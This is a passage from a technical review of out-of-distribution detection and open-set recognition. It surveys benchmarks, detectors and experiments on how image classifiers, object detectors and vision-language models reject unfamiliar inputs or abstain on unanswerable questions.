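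Experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, switching to raw scores raised the average AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.902. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 0.760 to 0.858.

Most of the gain on Places365 came from far unknowns. Using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability cut FPR95 from 59% to 6% on computer-generated blobs and from 86% to 72% on textures. On photographs of scenes outside the 365 categories, FPR95 was 88% with the highest probability and 89% with the highest raw score, so the change did not improve the rejection of near unknowns at that threshold.

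Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the number of classes does not affect raw scores, because they need not add up to one. This is true of each individual score, but the highest score can rise as classes are added because, as with the radar templates, each new class gives an unknown input another chance to score well.

### From 50 known classes to 1,000

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) directly tested how the number of classes affects rejection. They trained networks of the same design on randomly chosen sets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class. The unknown inputs were always plants, textures and two collections of scenes. When inputs were scored by their highest class probability, average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

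The rise is very large, given that the unknowns did not change. By the earlier arithmetic, going from 50 to 1,000 classes would leave the error at 17% if different classes' errors always coincided, and raise it to 98% if they were independent. The measured result lies between the two, but the comparison is rough because the threshold also moved. Look-alike classes lower the highest probability the model assigns to a known image, so engineers have to lower the threshold to keep accepting 95% of known images, and more unknowns get through.

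Huang and Li designed their own method, MOS (minimum others score), to avoid this problem:

1. Divide the thousand classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts.
2. Add a class called "others" to each group, and apply softmax within each group separately. During training, a husky counts as a husky in the animal group and as "others" in the remaining seven.
3. For a new image, find the group that gives "others" the lowest probability. Reject the image if even that probability is high.

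With MOS, doubt between a husky and a malamute no longer affects the score, because both belong to the animal group and neither adds to "others". With 1,000 classes, MOS had an average FPR95 of 40%, compared with 77% for the highest probability. On the plant images, increasing the number of classes from 50 to 1,000 raised FPR95 by less than 5 percentage points with MOS and by 42 with the highest probability. Much of the increase on those images therefore came from how the highest-probability score treated similar classes, and a better score could avoid it.

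However, all these unknowns were fairly far from the known classes. Grouping helps a network recognize that a texture is not an animal, but the animal group may well give "others" a low probability for an unfamiliar breed of dog, because it does belong to that group.

MOS also did worse in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. On the thousand-class list, its AUROC was 0.73 for near unknowns and 0.83 for far ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 for the highest probability. They used a different network, and training it with MOS lowered its accuracy on known classes from 76% to 73%, which may explain some of the difference.

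Having few classes does not solve the problem if people can submit any image. MonuMAI, a public app that identifies the style of monuments in photographs, covers only four styles, including Gothic and Baroque. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that over more than four years, users have sent the app blurred pictures, ordinary buildings and images with no monument at all. The app often confidently assigns one of its four labels to a building in another style. The paper's remedy is a chain of yes-or-no filters that sorts images from the broadest distinction to the finest, similar to Huang and Li's groups. The filters significantly reduced false detections of monuments.

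### Better classifiers and near unknowns

A better network may make up for a larger number of classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested three methods on several small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC. On a benchmark with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, they kept the highest class probability as the score but trained the network better, for example for longer and on more varied versions of each image. AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827, compared with 0.793 for the best published result among the specialized methods they considered.

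They explain the correlation by arguing that a more accurate network tends to be better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, which would make low confidence a more reliable warning. But calibration on known classes does not determine what a network does with unknown ones, for the same reason that Chow's rule does not cover them. The correlation therefore supports the claim better than this explanation does.

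This result is consistent with Huang and Li's. Vaze and colleagues compared networks with the same list of classes, while Huang and Li lengthened the list, which also makes known classes harder to identify. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy on known classes fell from 86% with 200 classes to 76% with 1,000, even though the network for 1,000 classes was larger. The near AUROC of the highest probability also fell, from 0.83 to 0.76.

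Vaze and colleagues tested near unknowns using ImageNet's tree of concepts, in which, for example, an elephant is a mammal and a mammal is a vertebrate. They measured how far other classes in the tree were from the thousand known ones, then chose 1,000 close classes and 1,000 distant ones as unknowns. Across different types of network, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones, so better classifiers do tend to be better at rejecting near unknowns.

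Near unknowns are still harder to detect than far ones. Detection based on the classifier's highest raw output gave an AUROC of 0.787 for distant classes and 0.728 for close ones. For a network trained on bird species, AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.793 when the unknown species were more similar to those in training. In the same test with aircraft, it fell from 0.907 to 0.823.

Vaze and colleagues also chose unknown classes at random and found that increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while openness, by the formula from the first section, rose from 18% to 59%. The design almost guarantees a small drop, because AUROC is an average over unknown images, and random samples from the same pool should have similar averages whatever their size. The result is therefore weak evidence that rejection survives the second kind of widening, more kinds of unknown.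 When a real domain widens, the mix of unknowns can change too, and replacing distant classes with close ones lowered AUROC about ten times as much as adding 9,000 random classes.

### Current results on near and far unknowns

The table shows AUROC for five of the roughly 40 methods that Zhang and colleagues compared. The nearest-neighbours method scores an image by its distance from training images in feature space, and ASH simplifies a network's internal activations before computing a score.

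| Score | 10 classes, near / far | 200 classes, near / far | 1,000 classes, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Highest raw score | 0.875 / 0.911 | 0.829 / 0.911 | 0.765 / 0.896 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 / 0.896 | 0.803 / 0.902 | 0.748 / 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |

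The 200-class and 1,000-class tests use the same unknowns, although the networks differ. Going from 200 to 1,000 classes hurt detection of near unknowns more than far unknowns for all five methods. ASH's AUROC rose from 0.939 to 0.957 on far unknowns but fell from 0.824 to 0.782 on near ones. Nearest neighbours has the highest AUROC of the five with ten classes but the lowest near AUROC with 1,000, so a detector chosen on a small benchmark could easily be the wrong one for a large benchmark.

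Newer networks have made far unknowns much easier to reject. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on networks trained to name ImageNet's thousand classes. Huang and Li used three of the same collections of unknowns. The table gives FPR95, using the most accurate network for the 2026 column.

| Unknown images | Highest probability, 2021 | Best method, 2021 | Best method, 2026 |
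|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 64% | 9% | 1% |
| Scenes (Places) | 81% | 50% | 25% |
| Textures | 83% | 50% | 21% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because the best method differs between collections and an engineer would have to choose one without knowing which unknowns will turn up. The 2026 network had also trained on the larger version of ImageNet before learning the thousand classes, so it may have seen labelled examples of some of the "unknown" objects. On the other hand, some of the older collections mistakenly include objects from known classes, which worsens the FPR95 of a detector that correctly accepts them.

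The same network's best FPR95 on near unknowns was 17% for NINCO and 33% for SSB-hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a known class. Annotators re-examined these using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model. They found that 962 showed a known class and 980 were too unclear to label. The other 655 showed something identifiable outside the known classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

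FPR95 on these 655 images was 65% for the most accurate network and at least 64% for every network of this kind. These rates are not typical for near unknowns, because the collection consists of images that human checkers had already failed to catch. But the collection is a good test of whether more accurate networks also reject better when the unknowns are very close. The least accurate network named 85% of known images correctly and had an FPR95 of 80%. The most accurate network named 92% correctly, so it made a little over half as many naming errors, but it accepted only about a fifth fewer unknowns.

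The 655 images come from ImageNet, so a detector cannot pick them out by their style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) showed that many modern detectors respond more to changes in style than to new classes, using images chosen to differ from ImageNet in class but as little as possible in style. On these images, the improvements of many newer methods disappeared. Detection has since got better, and the best FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found on ImageNet-OOD was 19%.

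Zhang and colleagues tested how style affects known classes with a version of their benchmark whose known images included corrupted photographs and pictures in other artistic styles. All the methods they tried had significant difficulty with it.

### Objects that the detector never notices

An object detector finds objects in a picture, draws a box around each one and names it. Only these boxes get a rejection score. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that an unknown object without a box never gets a score, so it has no effect on AUROC or FPR95.

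Suppose a camera system passes 100 unfamiliar animals on a road. It draws boxes around 40 of them, correctly rejects 38 of those as unknown, and labels the other two as horses. It accepts only 5% of the unknown animals it boxes, but it misses the other 60 animals completely.

In an older benchmark, a widely used detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one collection of unknowns, so the published AUROC and FPR95 figures for that collection covered only about 40% of its images. Montoya and colleagues also found people in some of the supposedly unknown images, although "person" was a known class.

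A new benchmark has near, far and farther unknowns. For a detector that knows dogs, horses and couches, the near unknowns include foxes, zebras and beds. The farther unknowns are everyday images given to a detector trained on driving scenes. The evaluation also measured how many unknown objects the detector found and how many it mistook for known ones.

Detectors missed far and farther unknowns more often than near ones, but were less likely to give them a known label. Far unknowns are easy when a benchmark scores whole images, but they can be harder than near ones when a system has to find the object first. Montoya and colleagues consider a missed object potentially as dangerous as a mislabelled one.

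### Models that accept any label in words

An image-text model seems to avoid the problem of a fixed list of labels. It learns from internet images and captions to place pictures and phrases in the same feature space. A user types a list of labels, and the model picks the one most similar to the picture. The user can change the list without retraining the model, and the training data probably included pictures of most kinds of object.

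A vision-language model still has to pick from the list of classes the user gives it. If the list consists of "husky" and "teapot" and the picture shows a combine harvester, the model will choose one of those two labels. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an unknown class for such a model as one missing from the user's list, even if it was common in training.

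One study tested six models on 50,000 ImageNet images, first with all 1,000 labels and then with each image's correct label removed. It set the threshold to keep 95% of the correct answers from the first run. Even with the best score for each model, 42% to 54% of the accepted answers came from the second run, where every answer was wrong. The models accepted an answer for 53% to 69% of the images in that run. The test is demanding because removing "husky", for example, leaves the most closely related breeds on the list.

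Adding a class for every noun in the language would not solve the problem. When Miller and colleagues added more and more classes related to the ImageNet classes, leaving out the closest relatives, both accuracy and rejection got worse. A model can assign any new label to images that belong under another one, and a finite list still leaves out new products, rare species and things that nobody thought to name.

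Among the six models, the more accurate ones were also better at rejection, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary networks. The pattern did not hold for seven object detectors that accept labels in words. The detector best at finding known objects was the worst at rejecting unknown ones.

Extra words are more useful if the system treats them as reasons to reject. These are called negative labels, and confusion between two of them does no harm because either one leads to rejection. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a score that gives the known labels' share of an image's total similarity:

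$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{similarity to known labels}}{\text{similarity to known labels} + \text{similarity to negative labels}}$$

The method exponentiates the similarities first, so small differences between them have a large effect on the score. Suppose a picture of a Denison barb has a raw similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray", which is on the list, and 0.33 to "Denison barb". If "Denison barb" is a negative label, it gets about 20 times the weight of "electric ray" at the method's usual setting. The score is then about 5%, and the system rejects the picture. If the only negative label is "teapot", with a similarity of 0.15, the score is almost 100% and the system accepts the fish as an electric ray.

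The choice of negative labels therefore matters a great deal. The table shows average FPR95 over eight image-text models on the 655 difficult images.

| Negative labels | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 78% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 75% |
| 500 outlier categories proposed by a language model | 70% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of known classes, proposed by a language model | 59% |
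| The correct names of the 522 unknown classes | 14% |

Given the correct names of the unknown classes as negative labels, the models could separate most of the unknowns from the known classes, so their features contain much of the necessary information. In real use, nobody will have those names in advance, and asking a language model for closely related names closed only about 30% of the gap between using no negative labels and using the correct ones.

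Even meaningless negative labels can help a model reject unfamiliar images. Miller and colleagues added 2,500 random strings of letters, like "braxl", to one model's list of labels. When the correct label was missing, the number of images given a wrong label from the original list fell from 50,000 to 22,872. But accuracy on known classes also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some familiar images matched the nonsense words best.

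Another approach is to create near unknowns for training. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start with a known image, such as a panda among bamboo, and have an image generator gradually replace the panda with other parts of the scene. The result looks much like the original but no longer shows the known class. Training an image-text model on such pictures raised AUROC by 2.8 points and lowered FPR95 by 11.1 points compared with earlier methods. Their main test used the same plants, scenes and textures as Huang and Li's, so those gains may not carry over to near unknowns.

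### Questions that a picture cannot answer

Some vision-language models write free text about a picture or video, so they can say that they do not know without needing a list of labels or a threshold. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested whether they do this when the evidence is missing. The benchmark has 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physical scenes. In each pair, the model can work out the answer to one question, and a single change makes the other unanswerable. For example, a wall may hide the place where two objects collide, or the video may stop before a tumbling die comes to rest. In other pairs, the video stays the same but the question changes to one that has no answer, such as one about a ball of a colour that does not appear.

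Their score rewards a model only if it answers the answerable questions correctly and abstains more often on the unanswerable ones:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstentions} - \text{false abstentions})$$

All three quantities are rates. A model gets zero if it always abstains or never abstains. The table shows four of the 16 models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one telling them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

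| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it may abstain | 65% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (less reasoning), ordinary | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.197 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (less reasoning), told it may abstain | 71% | 86% | 4.9% | 0.568 |
| GPT-5 High, ordinary | 70% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.064 |
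| GPT-5 High, told it may abstain | 71% | 57% | 1.4% | 0.400 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, ordinary | 47% | 43% | 2.8% | 0.160 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, told it may abstain | 46% | 76% | 25.6% | 0.215 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score with an ordinary prompt, 0.292. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention here. GPT-5 High answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Flash but abstained on only 10% of the unanswerable ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49%. Newer models have come out since, so these rates may be out of date.

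Giving models permission to abstain helped a great deal and reduced accuracy only slightly for most of them. It works somewhat like a stricter threshold, because false abstentions also rose. The false abstention rate stayed below 5% for the Gemini and GPT-5 models in the table, but Gemma, a much smaller model, declined to answer a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

Models were about four times as likely to detect a false premise in a question as to detect that the video lacked the necessary evidence. On scenes such as tumbling dice, Gemini 3.1 Pro with its normal amount of reasoning abstained on 55% of questions with a false premise but on only 7% of questions about videos that ended before the outcome. A model can often detect a false premise about a colour or an object from the wording alone, but to detect a missing outcome it has to identify what the video does not show.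 Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and 87% to 99% of these answers described something that was not in the video.

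## Experiments on why detectors accept the unfamiliar

Benchmarks measure how often detectors accept unfamiliar images but don't explain why. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes inside the networks. They conclude that the popular detectors measure the wrong quantity and that no adjustment to the scores will fix this.

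### Far from training, or unsure of the label

Most image detectors take one of two measurements from a network trained only to name known classes. Feature-based detectors, such as those that use the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training. Uncertainty-based detectors, such as those that use the highest class probability, measure how uncertain the network's prediction is among the known labels. Engineers want to know whether the input belongs to any known class at all, which neither type of detector measures.

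Li and colleagues showed how distance-based detection can fail by training a small network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of test images correctly. When they added dogs as an unknown class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. To recognize cats, the network only had to separate them from vehicles. A feature that responds to fur would be enough for that, so the network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs.

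Uncertainty failed to identify unfamiliar inputs in a similar test with a network trained on cars and trucks. The network labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Whether an unknown is near or far for a network depends on the features it has learned, so a dog can be a near unknown for a vehicle recognizer even though people would call it a far one. Training on only two classes does little to make a network learn many features.

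Networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes have the same problems in milder forms. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a network is rightly unsure which label to choose. Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores separated only these photographs from unknown classes in ImageNet-OOD, and found an AUROC of about 0.6. The scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which networks often labelled with high confidence. The highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three collections of unknowns.

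They also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. FPR95 was about 95% for sentence pairs based on image captions and 83–88% for pairs made up of a question and a Wikipedia sentence. The caption result isn't clearly a failure, because those pairs use the same three labels as the training data, and accepting them is appropriate if BART labels them correctly. The result for question pairs is more worrying because they are labelled by whether the sentence answers the question, and none of BART's three labels means that.

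### Missing features and new features

The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, offers an explanation for why detectors work as well as they do if networks learn so little about unknown classes. It holds that detectors based on the highest raw score respond mainly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. Suppose a network has learned features for wheels, wings and fur. A photograph of a teapot activates few of them, so every class gets a low raw score and the detector rejects the photograph, even if the network has no feature for spouts.

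In a network with six known classes, images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of unknown classes about six. Blurring the main object in each photograph while leaving the background sharp showed which features depended on the object. Familiar object features accounted for nearly all the variation in scores among 857 images of unknown classes. Further experiments then tested three predictions of the hypothesis.

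| Prediction | Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a known object makes it look unfamiliar | Known objects sharp, then blurred | 0.671, then 0.540 |
| Training on extra classes gives better features | 10 training classes, then 90 | 0.757, then 0.886 |
| The highest raw score beats the Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis, then raw score, on close unknowns for ImageNet | 0.515, then 0.732 |

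All three predictions held in these experiments, but later work casts doubt on the third. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on their difficult ImageNet images, and versions of the Mahalanobis distance performed best for six of eight networks. These versions first rescale every input's feature vector to the same length. Rescaling removes the overall strength of the features' response, which is the signal that the familiarity hypothesis relies on, so the pattern of features must also contain useful information.

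By contrast, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that scores sensitive to the overall strength of the features consistently showed promise, including on a large benchmark. The hypothesis therefore seems to describe an important part of what detectors do, but probably not all of it. The blurring experiment also used only eight known classes, and because blurring leaves an object's outline intact, the experiment can miss features that respond only to shape.

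The hypothesis predicts specific failures. A detector may reject a tank half hidden behind a wall because fewer of its familiar features are visible. It may accept an unknown vehicle parked beside a known one because the known vehicle supplies all the familiar features. It may also accept an unknown object that shares features with a known class, as the dogs did with the cat class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

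### How much the features reveal

A detector can fail because the network never learned the necessary features, or because the detector uses the features badly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both known and unknown images, then tested it on new images from the same sources. They call this classifier an oracle because real detectors never see the unknowns in advance. They treat its AUROC as a ceiling for any feature-based detector and call the difference between that AUROC and 1 the irreducible error.

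The largest network tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was pretrained on internet-scale data, but its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5 percentage points. This error is irreducible only for a linear classifier using that network's features. A more flexible classifier might find a distinction that a linear one misses, and another network might learn the missing features.

Most detectors do much worse than this ceiling, and irrelevant features are a large part of the reason. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown class differs from the known ones in only one feature, by five standard deviations. A score based on that feature alone would have an AUROC above 0.999. A distance that sums the squared differences across all 1,000 features would have an AUROC of only about 0.65, because chance variation in the other 999 hides most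 of the difference.

Li and colleagues tested this by using both known and unknown images to choose which directions in feature space to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks, and almost closed the gap to the ceiling for the two transformers. But the directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made the same detector much worse at rejecting textures and plants, so an engineer can't choose the right directions without knowing which unknowns will turn up.

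### Recognizing a collection instead of novelty

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of what a detector learns from one collection of unfamiliar inputs carries over to another. They used 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100. In the first test, they fitted a detector to half of a collection and tested it on the other half. In the second, they fitted it to several collections and tested it on a new one. The table gives average AUROC.

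| Detector | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fitted to any unknowns | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear classifier on features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| Small neural network on features | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |

With CIFAR-100, training on examples of unfamiliar inputs made detection of new ones worse than using no such examples. With ImageNet, such training helped, but about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared when the classifiers were tested on a new collection of unfamiliar inputs. They had mostly learned to recognize the particular collections in their training data.

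The reason is geometric. Each collection of unknowns lies in some direction from the known images in feature space, and a linear classifier learns that direction. Let *L* be how far a new collection lies from the known images, in standard deviations, and let θ be the angle between its direction and the average direction of the training collections. The separation that the classifier loses by training on the wrong collections is

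$$L \times (1 - \cos\theta)$$

A classifier keeps a fraction cos θ of its separation, where θ is the angle between the two directions, so it loses everything when they are at right angles. When the inputs to the classifier showed which known class an image was close to, cos θ averaged 0.42 on ImageNet, so a classifier would lose 58% of its separation. When the inputs left this information out, for example because the distances to all classes were sorted from smallest to largest, cos θ averaged 0.91 and the loss would be 9%. Lee and Kang also found that tuning a single constant on a separate validation collection did no harm. Engineers can therefore use sample unknowns safely if the detector learns very little from them.

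These results support the claim that features that expose one kind of unknown do not expose another. They also weaken the case for using the ceiling as a target. Li and colleagues trained and tested their linear classifier on the same collection, so its high AUROC partly reflects recognition of that collection. On ImageNet, the detector trained without unknowns trailed the linear classifier by about 10 points when the classifier had been trained on the test collection, but by only 2.5 when it hadn't. Existing detectors may therefore be closer to what is achievable than the ceiling suggests.

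Balachandran (2026) challenges pessimism about detectors in *Decodable but Not Detectable* by showing that one striking failure came from a mistake in the benchmark. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The benchmark used memos as the unknown class, but the training data contained memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911.

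Such mistakes cannot explain most failures, though. Balachandran tested 24 standard pairs of known and unknown collections for them, got only one positive result, and attributed it to real difficulty. In 19 correctly built settings, a linear classifier that had seen the unknowns had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that had not seen them matched it. Balachandran describes this gap as the same one Li and colleagues found.

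### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure uses sample unknowns to train the network itself. Engineers add a collection of outliers to the training data and teach the network to be maximally unsure about them. With ten known classes, the ideal response to an outlier is a probability of 10% for each. The training process minimizes

$$\text{error on known images} + \alpha \times \text{distance from equal probabilities on outliers}$$

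where α sets how much the outliers count.

Li and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure to an ordinary one. Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on variations of known inputs, such as blurred or noisy images and photographs of the same classes from other collections. A network trained to be unsure about many kinds of unusual images may also become unsure about known objects in unusual conditions. For a tank recognizer trained in summer and used in snow, that loss would outweigh the better detection of new classes.

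Outlier exposure also seems to help less in larger domains. Wang and colleagues found that it was the best method on standard benchmarks but did poorly at scale. This may be because any sample of outliers covers a smaller share of the unknowns in a larger domain. More varied samples should help, and Lee and Kang's fitted detectors did lose less performance on new collections when trained on more collections.

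Another option is to train on outliers that resemble the known classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared house numbers, everyday objects and generated near unknowns as training outliers for CIFAR-100, and its results supported using the near ones. But training on near outliers does not solve the problem of rejecting near unknowns. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained an image-text model on edited pictures, such as the panda scenes, and its FPR95 was 17% on far unknowns and 72% on near ones. The same kind of model without this training had 26% and 75%, so even artificial near unknowns helped mostly with far ones.

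### Adding an "other" class

Another remedy is to add an "other" class and train the network on sample outliers. The network may then learn to recognize only outliers similar to those samples. Li and colleagues tested this with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", since they resemble cups. It failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" class.

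An "other" class therefore works well when engineers can list most of the inputs the system will receive. A factory camera that sorts three parts might see only a few kinds of foreign object, and photographs of those could be enough examples. The class helps much less as the variety of unknowns grows, and an opponent can look for objects that the examples leave out. For a system with no fixed list of classes, it is unclear what "other" should contain.

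The familiarity experiments suggest that extra images are more useful when they keep their separate labels. In the test with 90 training classes, the network had to name only ten of them, and another ten classes served as unknowns. Training it to distinguish the other 80 training classes as well raised AUROC by 13 points. The score still used only the ten classes the network had to name, so the extra classes could improve the features without giving unknown inputs more chances to match a label.

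This result differs from Huang and Li's finding that rejection gets worse with more known classes, because their score included every added class. Training on many classes but accepting only a few could help a recognizer with few targets and many kinds of unknown. But all 100 classes in the experiment came from CIFAR-100, so the gain may be smaller when the unknowns come from somewhere else.

### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

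Ensembles use several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Bayesian methods apply the same idea to a single network by estimating a range of plausible weights. Both are meant to separate uncertainty caused by limited training data from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image.

Li and colleagues object that more training data reduces this disagreement among plausible networks but doesn't make unknown inputs more familiar. Unlimited images of cats and trucks would determine every weight, so all plausible networks would agree even on dogs, which they were never trained to classify. They tested the argument with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, which classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the number of training images grew, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary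 network.

This is a good argument against treating disagreement as a measure of novelty, but the experiment covers only the last layer. That layer has relatively few weights, and enough data can determine them. A full network has many more, so two networks could agree on every known image and still disagree about airplanes, which neither was trained on. The extreme case therefore does not necessarily apply to ensembles of separately trained networks.

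A more practical weakness of ensembles is that their members can share the same mistake, as the radar study by Flynn and colleagues also suggested. If every network learns to recognize cats by their fur, they will all accept dogs as cats. Ensembles should help most when known classes vary more than a small training set shows, because different networks then make different errors. They offer little protection against a new class that every network confuses with the same known class.

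### Generative models

A generative model learns what the known inputs look like without having to tell the classes apart, so one trained on cats could flag a dog as unfamiliar. Engineers often use the density the model assigns to an input as a score for how familiar it is, but even a perfect density model can rank inputs badly, as discussed in the section on theory.

A more accurate model can make a worse detector. Suppose known inputs follow a normal curve with mean 0 and unknown inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the score is the density under a normal curve that matches the known inputs perfectly, AUROC is 0.855. Moving that curve's centre to −10 makes it describe the known inputs poorly but raises AUROC to 0.921. The moved curve rates smaller values as more familiar, which helps because the unknown inputs tend to be larger.

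Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. They started with the density model behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its measured spread with a crude one that treats all directions alike. The fit to known images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They also tested a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise. The model was trained only on ImageNet but often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately, so its restoration error was a very poor way to detect textures. The same error detected plants reasonably well.

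Jaziri and colleagues agree that a single density or error is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they are more optimistic about diffusion models. Their method, DISC, adds different amounts of noise to an image, has the model remove it, and compares the results with the original using several measures of similarity. It keeps all the measurements instead of reducing them to one number. DISC matched or beat the best existing detectors on image and tabular data, and it could also distinguish different kinds of unfamiliar input.

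Distinguishing blurred images of known classes from images of new classes is useful when both known and unknown inputs become more varied. A system should still name a known vehicle in a blurred picture but reject a new kind of vehicle, and a single score can't show whether the image is blurred or the class is new. DISC's results show that the failure of simple density scores doesn't extend to generative models in general, though they don't establish that DISC can handle every new class.

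### Larger models and more data

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues is that networks learn more features when they train on more varied data. Their own results show a large effect. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector using the network's highest raw score had an FPR95 of 80% with ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and 45% with the much larger ViT-G/14 DINOv2. On textures, FPR95 fell from 54% to 34%. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally helps, but argue that models gain the missing features very slowly as they grow.

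How well a network detects unfamiliar inputs depends on its training as well as its size and accuracy. Among 54 networks that Li and colleagues tested, AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that level, AUROC varied more, and the pretraining data made a large difference. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently, and found accuracy an unreliable guide to detection. The strong correlation that Vaze and colleagues found may therefore not hold when the training method changes. Changing the training objective has not provided an easy gain. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared four objectives and found that cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers, gave the most consistent results overall.

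Some of the benefit of pretraining comes from training on the unknowns themselves. Networks pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet did much better on ImageNet-OOD than their accuracy would suggest, but ImageNet-OOD consists of images from that same larger version. The result is therefore misleading as a test of novelty, though the advantage can be real in use. A target recognizer whose network was pretrained on images of buses, cranes and harvesters should be better at rejecting them. Broad pretraining helps a recognizer handle more known classes and more kinds of ordinary unknowns. It helps less with a vehicle that nobody has photographed or a decoy designed to match a known target.

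It also leaves too many errors for a search in which targets are rare. If 99% of inputs are unknown, a detector with an FPR95 of 45% accepts about 47 unknowns for every known input it accepts. The gains from scale are even smaller on very close unknowns. The largest network that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, DINOv3-7B, has more than 200 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images. With the best detector for each network, DINOv3-7B accepted only about a fifth fewer of their difficult images than ResNet-50 did.

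## Tests of whether language models and agents know their limits

Unlike an image recognizer, a language model has no list of known classes to compare inputs with, and it will attempt almost anything a user types. Anyone testing whether it abstains must therefore first decide which inputs it should decline. Abstaining here includes saying "I don't know", asking for missing information and pointing out that a question makes no sense.

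### What counts as unfamiliar without a class list

A model should abstain in at least four situations, and they differ in how much they resemble meeting an unknown class.

| Situation | Example | Does it resemble an unknown class? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented thing | The "Delta Air train crash", which never happened | Yes, because it was absent from training |
| An obscure fact | The birthday of a little-known researcher | Partly, because the training text may contain it once or not at all |
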